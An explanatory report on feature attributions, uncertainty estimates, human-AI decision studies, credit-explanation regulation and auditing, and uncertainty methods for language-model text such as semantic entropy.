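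A stable explanation is useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change, but stability does not show that the model relies on the right feature. The horse classifier was trained on many photographs with a copyright tag, so its epistemic uncertainty about a tagged photograph could well be low, and the rule would then allow a stable explanation based on the tag. Auditors also have reason to want attributions where epistemic uncertainty is high, because a shortcut is most likely to fail on unfamiliar cases, so the rule suits explanations for customers better than audits.

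Attributions can also explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) evaluated a method that computes feature attributions for each member of an ensemble and uses the variance of each feature's attributions across the members as its uncertainty score. If the members agree about the effect of a patient's age but disagree about the effect of a laboratory value, the laboratory value gets the higher uncertainty score.

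The variances of feature attributions across models need not add up to the variance of the prediction. Suppose two models both predict 0.6 for a loan applicant, against an average of 0.5. The first attributes +0.3 to income and −0.2 to debt, and the second attributes +0.1 to income and 0 to debt. Each feature's attribution has a variance of 0.01, but the prediction has a variance of zero because the differences cancel. A chart of the two variances would make the prediction look uncertain even though the models agree on it.

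Schiller and colleagues tested several versions of the method with eight measures on a table of wine ratings and on MNIST digits. One measure was repeatability, the rank correlation between uncertainty scores from repeated runs on the same wine. It was above 0.96 for LRP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, but about 0.01 for sampled SHAP and 0.12 for LIME, whose rankings were therefore close to random. SHAP and LIME did poorly because the method's theory requires an attribution without sampling error. However, sampled SHAP ranked first on a different measure, stability under small changes to the input.

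They also moved one wine feature four standard deviations above its average to see whether its uncertainty score would rise in the ranking. It rose for LRP and the gradient-based methods but fell for SHAP and LIME. When they inverted patches of MNIST images, the altered pixels fell in the ranking for every method. A deletion test was no more dependable. Removing a feature with a high uncertainty score should lower the uncertainty, but it can also create an unfamiliar input and raise it. The researchers also checked whether the deletion test ranked test cases similarly for different attribution methods, and found a correlation of 0.82 on the wine data and 0.04 on MNIST.

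Schiller and colleagues present the experiments, which used two datasets and 100 test cases in each of five rounds, as illustrations. The wine results are still encouraging for tables with a few numerical features, which are common in medicine and lending. An operator can repeat the most relevant test on the deployed system by moving one input well outside its usual range and checking whether the uncertainty score rises.

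## Whether people catch more errors when shown uncertainty or explanations

An uncertainty estimate or a heat map helps a patient only if it leads the doctor to a better decision. A doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis even when an uncertainty score correctly flags it, or may reject a correct diagnosis because of a heat map. Experiments with people measure how often such mistakes happen, and their results are less favourable to explanations than users' own ratings are.

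### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Studies of people who use models report three outcomes that readers often confuse. Trust is how much confidence users say they have in the model. Agreement is how often their decisions match its advice. Accuracy is how often the final decision is right.

Users can trust a model more and agree with it more often while the accuracy of their decisions stays almost the same. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 84 cases out of 100. Suppose also that an explanation makes users 2 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice and 10 points more likely to follow wrong advice. Per 100 cases, they gain about 1.7 correct decisions and lose 1.6.

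Much of the medical literature measures only trust. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rates only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 97 clinicians rated a type of heat map as trustworthy and easy to understand. In another, 118 non-experts understood, trusted and liked counterfactuals more than heat maps from LIME or LRP. These ratings don't show that the explanations would improve anyone's diagnoses.

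Higher accuracy can also simply reflect more agreement with the model. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anyone who agreed more was right more often. We therefore can't tell from this study whether the explanations would help a clinician reject bad advice.

### Clinicians and a biased model

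Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested good and bad advice on the same people. In the randomised trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first diagnosed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

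The table gives the change from the unaided 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial is therefore compatible with heat maps undoing more than half of the harm or adding to it, but not with their undoing all of it.

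*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps revealed the spurious feature by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, and the clinicians' accuracy fell by 9 points even with the heat maps.

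If these effects held on a real ward, advice without heat maps would raise average accuracy as long as the bias affected fewer than about a fifth of patients (2.9 / 14.2). With heat maps, the limit would be about a third. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could therefore keep a model that makes its doctors much worse at diagnosing one group.

Heat maps also added little to good advice in another of the eight studies in the review. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and because the conditions came in a fixed order, practice could account for some of the gains.

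### Seeing how a model works can hide its mistakes

A simpler model might be easier to correct than one that needs a heat map. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Four groups saw a model's prediction before giving their own, and a fifth group had no model. The model used two or eight features, and its formula was either shown or hidden. All four groups saw the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference between them came from how the model was presented.

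People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Despite this greater trust, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions. In the second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, trust did not differ significantly.

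The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the model priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In both experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. Their estimates also had larger errors for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the formula seems to have made the mistake harder to notice.

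Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its mistakes because of information overload. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before learning there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

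An epistemic uncertainty estimate is supposed to supply that kind of note automatically. But the researchers knew which apartments were odd and wrote the notes themselves, while a real estimate would miss some odd apartments and flag some ordinary ones. The notes also have to be rare to be useful. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone, so most of their changes to its predictions made them less accurate.

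### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in those studies the model alone was more accurate than the person and the model together. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51.1% accurate, people with the model's help were 74.6% accurate, and the model alone was 87.0% accurate. When the model is so much better than people, anything that makes them agree with it raises their accuracy.

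Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each task in each condition. One group worked alone, one saw the model's recommendation with a calibrated confidence score, and the others also saw explanations. The explanations were highlighted influential words for the reviews and short written arguments for the law questions.

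On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement on book reviews or law questions either. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the model's mistakes there by themselves.

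This trial is often relevant to arguments for showing confidence scores, but it had no group that saw recommendations without them, so it can't show how much of the 89% came from the scores. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, which let them work out when to rely on the model. Hospital staff who hear about a sepsis case two weeks later don't get that training.

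The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which highlighted evidence for the opposite answer when the model's confidence was below its median. People then agreed with low-confidence advice less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The confidence score had worked well, since seven of the model's eight mistakes in 50 reviews were in the low-confidence half. But 18 of the 25 recommendations in that half were right, so being more sceptical of all of them would lead people to reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

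### Prediction sets as advice

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers that is longer when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with people recruited online. The tasks were to identify objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in Reddit comments, and types of name in Wikipedia sentences. Participants received no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set.

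The researchers set the coverage of the conformal sets to match that of the three-answer lists. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 answers for objects, 2.5 for emotions and 1.8 for name types. On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given three answers. They were not always faster than people without help.

Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people used the uncertainty conveyed by a set's size. A simpler explanation may be that a set with one answer acts as a recommendation, and a person who follows it can't wrongly choose one of the two extra answers that a fixed list would include. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because no group saw shorter lists of a fixed length. Under either explanation, the result favours conformal sets for a hospital choosing between the two displays.

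*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. Suppose a doctor is shown a set with 90% coverage that contains pneumonia and heart failure. The doctor can't tell from the set which is more likely, and the 90% is an average over all patients. If the doctor has examined the patient and suspects a third diagnosis, the set doesn't show how much to trust that suspicion. Calibrated probabilities for each diagnosis would be easier to combine with what the doctor already knows.

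### What readers infer from a language model's wording

Language models usually answer in fluent prose, and readers judge from that prose how far to believe the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The calibration gap is the difference between the two calibration errors, and the discrimination gap is the difference between the two AUROCs.

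When readers saw the models' usual explanations, their confidence was less reliable than the models' own. The researchers then matched the wording of each explanation to the model's confidence, so that it expressed doubt when the model was unsure. This narrowed the gaps in calibration and discrimination between readers and models for all three language models tested, although readers generally remained less well calibrated than the models. The evidence for the narrower discrimination gap was very strong in two of the three experiments and moderate in the third. Readers' trust therefore matched the models' accuracy more closely, which is more useful than higher trust, but this result doesn't show whether they made better decisions.

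Some recent trials of AI assistance measure decisions without showing what uncertainty or explanations contribute. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which physicians listed up to three diagnoses for each patient. The list included the correct diagnosis in 65% of 120 consultations without AI and 75% of 140 with it. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 22.6. The trial compared AI assistance with no assistance, so the gain may come entirely from the suggested diagnoses.

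### When to send the case to a person instead

Selective prediction sends uncertain cases to a person, who doesn't have to interpret an uncertainty score. Whether it works depends on how often the person gets those cases wrong.

In the example from the first section, the model made 500 errors in 10,000 predictions, and 300 of them were among the 1,000 it flagged, so it was right on 70% of the flagged cases. If a reviewer decides those cases alone and gets 85% right, 150 errors remain among them, and the total falls from 500 to 350. A reviewer who gets 70% right leaves the total at 500, and one who gets 60% right raises it to 600. The reviewer's average accuracy on all cases isn't enough to predict the result, because cases that are hard for a model may be hard for people too.

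Displaying the score beside all 10,000 predictions would let staff overrule any of them. Of the 9,000 confident predictions, 8,800 are right. If staff overrule 3% of those, they introduce 264 errors, more than the 200 they could correct. Routing only the other 1,000 predictions to staff prevents this and gives them a tenth as many cases to read. Displaying the score is better when staff have important information that the model lacks, such as how a patient looks today, and can use it selectively.

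The beer reviews allow a rough estimate of how accurate the decisions would have been if people had judged only the half where the model was less confident. The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews in the other half. If people working alone had judged their 25 with their usual 82% accuracy, the combined accuracy would have been 89%. That is the same as when people saw every recommendation with its confidence, but they would have judged half as many reviews. If they had been only 75% accurate on those reviews, the combined accuracy would have been about 86%.

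A deferral system learns from data which cases to pass to a person. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, CoDoC. It needs the diagnostic model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. From these it estimates whether the clinician or the model does better at each score, and it defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores because a hospital may have few confirmed cases.

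For example, suppose a range of low scores, which the model classifies as "no cancer", contains 4% of all cancers and 10% of all healthy women. Clinicians would find half of those cancers and wrongly recall 5% of those women. Deferring these cases to clinicians would raise sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by 2 points and lower specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, by half a point. CoDoC defers them unless the developer gives specificity more than four times the weight of sensitivity.

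Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer. Two readers normally examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC passed its uncertain cases to this process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, and the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. With a different setting, sensitivity rose from 67.6% to 71.0%, but specificity fell to 95.1%. The researchers classed that specificity as "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of 5 points. However, a fall of 1 point means about ten more healthy women recalled per 1,000.

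On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved only three of five commercial tuberculosis systems, raising their specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points. All five systems were better than the radiologists overall, so a person who is worse on average can still help if they do better than the model at some of the model's scores. To find out why the other two systems did not improve, the researchers trained the deferral rule on the test cases, which should make it look better than it is. The rule still barely improved on the model alone, so no rule based on those two models' confidence could have gained much. A hospital can run the same check before it pays radiologists to review cases.

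Adding an uncertainty estimate can also reduce the number of cases that people have to review. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) compared two methods for deciding which patients a model should defer to a person when detecting fluid around the lungs. Both had an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are right. The method that used uncertainty deferred 36% of patients, and the other deferred 69%.

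The CoDoC results come from replaying past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical settings hypothetical. The readers gave their opinions during ordinary screening, without knowing that a model would later pass some of the cases to them. A radiologist who receives only the difficult third of mammograms may become more careful, more tired, or more likely to expect cancer. The error rate that justified the deferral rule would then no longer apply, and the hospital would have to measure it again with the rule in use.

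Also sending a reviewer a random sample of confident cases would expose some of the errors that routing by confidence misses. In the example with 10,000 predictions, a sample of 450 confident cases would contain about ten errors.

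## What lenders, regulators and outside auditors can ask of these tools

A hospital that checks a sample of its own model's predictions has the model, the patients' records and, eventually, the outcomes. A person refused a loan gets only a letter, and a regulator may have to start with whatever documents the lender supplies. Credit law in the United States and Europe entitles applicants to an explanation but lets lenders choose how to produce it.

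### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if it would puzzle the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

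The reasons must therefore be faithful to the model, which limits the attributions a lender can use. A letter based on conditional SHAP could cite a factor that the lender did not score, like the unused mortgage field in the earlier example.

The commentary describes two methods for choosing the reasons that comply, but it does not require any particular method. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

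| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Existing debts | 35 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 85 | 125 | 150 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 25 points on credit history when compared with applicants who barely passed, but 30 points on income when compared with all applicants. A letter could list all three factors here. According to the commentary, however, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so for a lender that scores 30 factors, the choice of comparison group can determine which four appear in the letter.

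When points add up, each shortfall is the factor's interventional SHAP score with the sign reversed, so the two permitted methods are SHAP with different baselines. A machine-learned model that combines factors has no separate points for each one, so the lender needs an attribution method to produce comparable figures. The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but similarity is hard to check when neither method applies directly to the model.

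The commentary also covers lenders that pass uncertain cases to a person. If an application is neither approved nor refused on its score and a staff member then refuses it, the lender's reasons must come from both the score and the staff member's assessment. Under Regulation B, a lender can't give "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as a reason, so "our model was uncertain" would probably be too vague as well. A lender that had enough data to decide can't cite missing information either.

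### What remains after the CFPB withdrew its circulars

The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. An endnote adds that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so the lender must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

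The endnote's description fits LIME, but not the exact Shapley values available for many tree-based models. A lender that uses those values still has to check that they answer the question in the letter.

A second circular, 2023-03, covered the sample forms that lenders use for these letters. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Its notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but bars the bureau from relying on the documents in the meantime (quoted in America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers for consumers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

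The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of which concerns refusal letters. The largest removes the provisions on disparate impact, where a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. A lender with a complex model still owes each refused applicant accurate reasons, but the bureau has withdrawn its clearest statement that a model's complexity does not excuse the lender from giving them.

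According to the 2022 circular, reasons help applicants correct mistakes or try to improve their credit. An attribution is better suited to correcting mistakes. An applicant who has never been bankrupt but sees "bankruptcy" listed as a reason knows what to dispute. But "number of accounts" doesn't show an applicant whether to open or close an account, and the lender can't rely on a complete attribution such as SHAP to find out either.

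FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on models for credit-card lending. Some tools gave reliable information about the models, but no tool was best for every purpose. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) therefore includes guidance on validating a technique in the context where the lender will use it.

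A lender can query the model directly to test whether an attribution tool picks the right factors for refusal letters. For each of 1,000 refused applications, it could replace the value of the first factor in the letter with a typical value among applicants who just passed, and run the model again. If the score rises by 30 points on average, compared with 8 for a randomly chosen factor, the tool is finding factors that matter. If changing a factor missing from the letters would raise the score by 40, the tool is leaving out a principal reason.

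### What bank supervisors look for

In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It divides validation into three parts: examining whether the model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring its performance as customers and markets change.

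Attributions belong to the first part. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as practical options when a model's theoretical construction is hard to evaluate. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are competent, independent and influential enough to get a model changed. An expert reviewing a SHAP chart would need all three qualities to insist on a different baseline.

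The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The OCC and the other two agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

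The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, introduces a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of newer AI systems. US federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. The framework creates no new duties for banks. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners can score each use on several factors, including whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a letter of refusal. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when the same input can produce different outputs.

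None of these documents requires a lender to estimate the uncertainty of each credit decision.

### Europe and medical devices

The main European ruling on automated credit decisions came from a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how an Austrian operator turned away a customer, known as CK, because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached it. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation would not meet this requirement.

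The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have altered the result. A company can find this out by querying the model directly, without an attribution. The answer would be more useful to an applicant than a US letter that lists only "income". If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, so a regulator or judge may see more than the applicant does.

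The European Union's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Four articles bear on explanations and uncertainty:

- Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations.
- Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can override the system and who know the danger of relying on it too much.
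- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.
- Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 to 15, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. None of the four articles prescribes an attribution method or requires an uncertainty estimate for each case.

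The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and for subgroups of patients, and encourages plans for monitoring performance after release. The confidence intervals measure uncertainty about a device's average performance. If a device finds a disease in 180 of 200 patients who have it, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 86% to 94%. A doctor can't tell from this interval whether the device is likely to be wrong about the next patient.

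### When the audited party chooses the explanation

These rules mostly let the organisation that must explain its decisions choose the method. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this makes attributions unsuitable when the organisation and the person seeking the explanation have opposing interests. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the lender used an unlawful factor, while the lender would prefer an explanation that shows only lawful ones.

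Their argument starts from the fact that a complex model has no single correct explanation to check the lender's chart against. The lender chose the model, the attribution method and the baseline, and other defensible choices might have produced an incompatible explanation. An auditor who receives only one explanation can't tell whether it is the most accurate or the most convenient. This problem can arise even when the lender's calculations are correct. As the points example shows, even a simple scorecard can give two different main reasons, and the regulation allows both. Operators can also deliberately manipulate the explanations and uncertainty estimates they report.

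An auditor with enough access to verify an explanation could also investigate the model directly, and might not need the explanation. This is more likely when the auditor has a specific question, such as whether postcode affects the score. An explanation is more likely to help when a model has 300 inputs and nobody knows where to look. Testing every pair of inputs would mean 44,850 combinations, and an attribution can suggest which to try first, as long as the auditor then tests those suggestions.

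Attributions are more useful to a developer who wants to find a model's faults. Such a developer has no reason to pick a flattering chart, can compare several methods and baselines, and can edit the input to check what the attributions suggest. The copyright tag in the horse photographs was found this way. The objection by Bordt and colleagues therefore concerns who chooses the explanation and who has to believe it. A SHAP chart that is good evidence for a lender's own engineers can be poor evidence in a lawsuit against the lender.

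Regulators could reduce the problem by specifying the method and baseline before the lender computes any attributions. The lender could still choose a model whose explanations look better. With a scorecard that adds up points, an auditor with the points table and the applicant's record can recompute the score by hand, so only the choice of comparison group remains open to dispute.

### What each level of access adds

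How much an auditor can establish depends mainly on whether they have only the operator's reports, can query the model, or can examine the model and its data.

| Access | What the auditor can test | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | Whether the stated reasons are specific and consistent with one another | Whether they are the model's actual reasons |
| Queries | Whether changing a factor changes the score | Whether the records are correct and the predictions come true |
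| Model, data and outcomes | Attributions with any baseline, calibration within groups, errors in the records | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |

An auditor may want to know whether a lender's letters give the true principal reasons for its decisions. The lender's reports may show that it was careless, for example if a letter cites a factor missing from the lender's own list of model inputs. But false letters can be perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't show that the stated reasons are true.

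With query access, the auditor can draw a random sample of refused applicants and test the reasons in their letters. If 5% of the letters are wrong and the test detects every wrong one, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a lender could otherwise supply 60 letters it had already checked.

An auditor who changes one factor at a time can miss a reason for a decision. If a bankruptcy and a high level of debt are each enough for a refusal, removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The auditor also has to remove both together. Queries are informative only if they reach the model that makes the real decisions, so the auditor needs proof that they do, such as the cryptographic proof that Rabanser proposes for confidence values.

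A bank that buys a model can be in a position similar to an outside auditor's. The Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology, but still recommends that the bank validate the product and compare its outputs with outcomes. The bank can do this by querying the model and using its own customers' records, without seeing inside the model.

An auditor with access to the data can find faults that they would miss by only querying the model. Suppose queries show that applicants with zero years at their address get low scores. The auditor might accept this as a penalty for having just moved. But the records could show that the lender's software enters zero whenever an applicant leaves the field blank, so the model is penalising people for an incomplete form.

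Applicants who can see their own data can find some errors of this kind. Colorado's new law on automated decisions gives people who receive an adverse decision the right to see and correct the personal data behind it, and to request human review where commercially reasonable. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

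Even full access doesn't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold and track whether they repay. If it approved 400 people with a predicted default risk of 20% and only 40 defaulted, its model would be overstating the risk for that group by a factor of two.

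## How uncertainty is estimated for generated text

A credit model assigns a probability to each of two outcomes, repayment and default. A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities measure how likely each token is to follow the preceding text, so they don't directly show whether the finished answer is right.

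### One answer, many wordings

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This can understate a model's confidence in an answer that can be worded in several ways. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the capital of Scotland as an example. Suppose a model writes "Edinburgh" with a probability of 35%, "It is Edinburgh" with 30%, "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" with 30%, and "Glasgow" with 5%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 35%, although 95% of the model's answers name Edinburgh.

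Sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities, shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 77%, and one of 200 tokens has less than 0.01%. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on school arithmetic problems. The paper's scores imply that the model solved about 83% of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning. Sequence probability had an expected calibration error of 82%, which is consistent with every long solution having a probability close to zero.

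The wordings that name Edinburgh add up to 95%, which is how often the model gives that answer. This figure equals the chance of being right only if the model is calibrated. It also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Herbold and Lemmerich note that changing the temperature in effect produces a different language model. An operator who lowers the temperature will see more agreement between answers, even though the model has no new information.

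### What each method needs

| Method | What it computes | Extra work per answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Probability of the answer's tokens | None | Token probabilities |
| Self-check | Probability that the model calls its own answer true | One short call | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The figure the model gives when asked | None, or one short call | Text |
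| Sample agreement | How well several answers match | Several more answers | Text |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the answers over different meanings | Several more answers, plus comparisons | Text, or token probabilities |
| Graph scores | Overall similarity of the answers | Several more answers, plus comparisons | Text |
| Probe | Output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations | Very little after training | Activations |

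*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit from the US healthcare company CVS Health that implements many of these methods. It warns that some commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities, so an outside auditor may have to work from the text alone.

Some variants of sequence likelihood correct for length by taking either the geometric mean of the token probabilities or the lowest one. Suppose a six-token answer has five tokens at 99% and one, the name of the city, at 40%. The geometric mean is 85%, which hides the doubt about the only word that matters, while the minimum is 40%.

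In the self-check, which researchers call P(True), the auditor shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the token "true". It therefore doesn't matter that the answer could be worded in many ways. Stated confidence takes even less work, because the model just writes a percentage. Both methods rely on the model's ability to judge itself, and Ou and colleagues point out that errors in this judgement add to errors in the answer. An auditor can also have a different model judge the answer.

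Agreement methods estimate a model's uncertainty by comparing its repeated answers to the same question. Counting exact matches is enough for a date or a number, but sentences can agree even when they are worded differently. The software therefore usually compares sentences using a second model trained to detect when one sentence implies or contradicts another.

A developer can collect a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on many questions and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer is right. Other probes predict semantic entropy instead, so developers can train them without knowing the correct answers. Probes add almost no computation to an answer, but each model needs its own, and a probe trained on trivia may not work on medical questions.

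### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures the spread of a model's answers after software has grouped those with the same meaning:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, *p*ᵢ.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Suppose seven of ten answers name Edinburgh in various wordings, two name Glasgow and one names Stirling. The shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. If all ten wordings differed, an entropy over exact wordings would also be 2.30, even though seven of the answers agree.

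This version only counts answers, so it needs only the generated text. Another version weights each answer by its token probabilities. Both versions need up to 90 comparisons for ten samples, because they check each of the 45 pairs in both directions.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues reported the first large test of semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They set out to detect "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that the model may give a different one if asked again. They did not claim to detect errors that a model repeats every time. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, on subjects including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping by meaning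 and 0.70 for the self-check.

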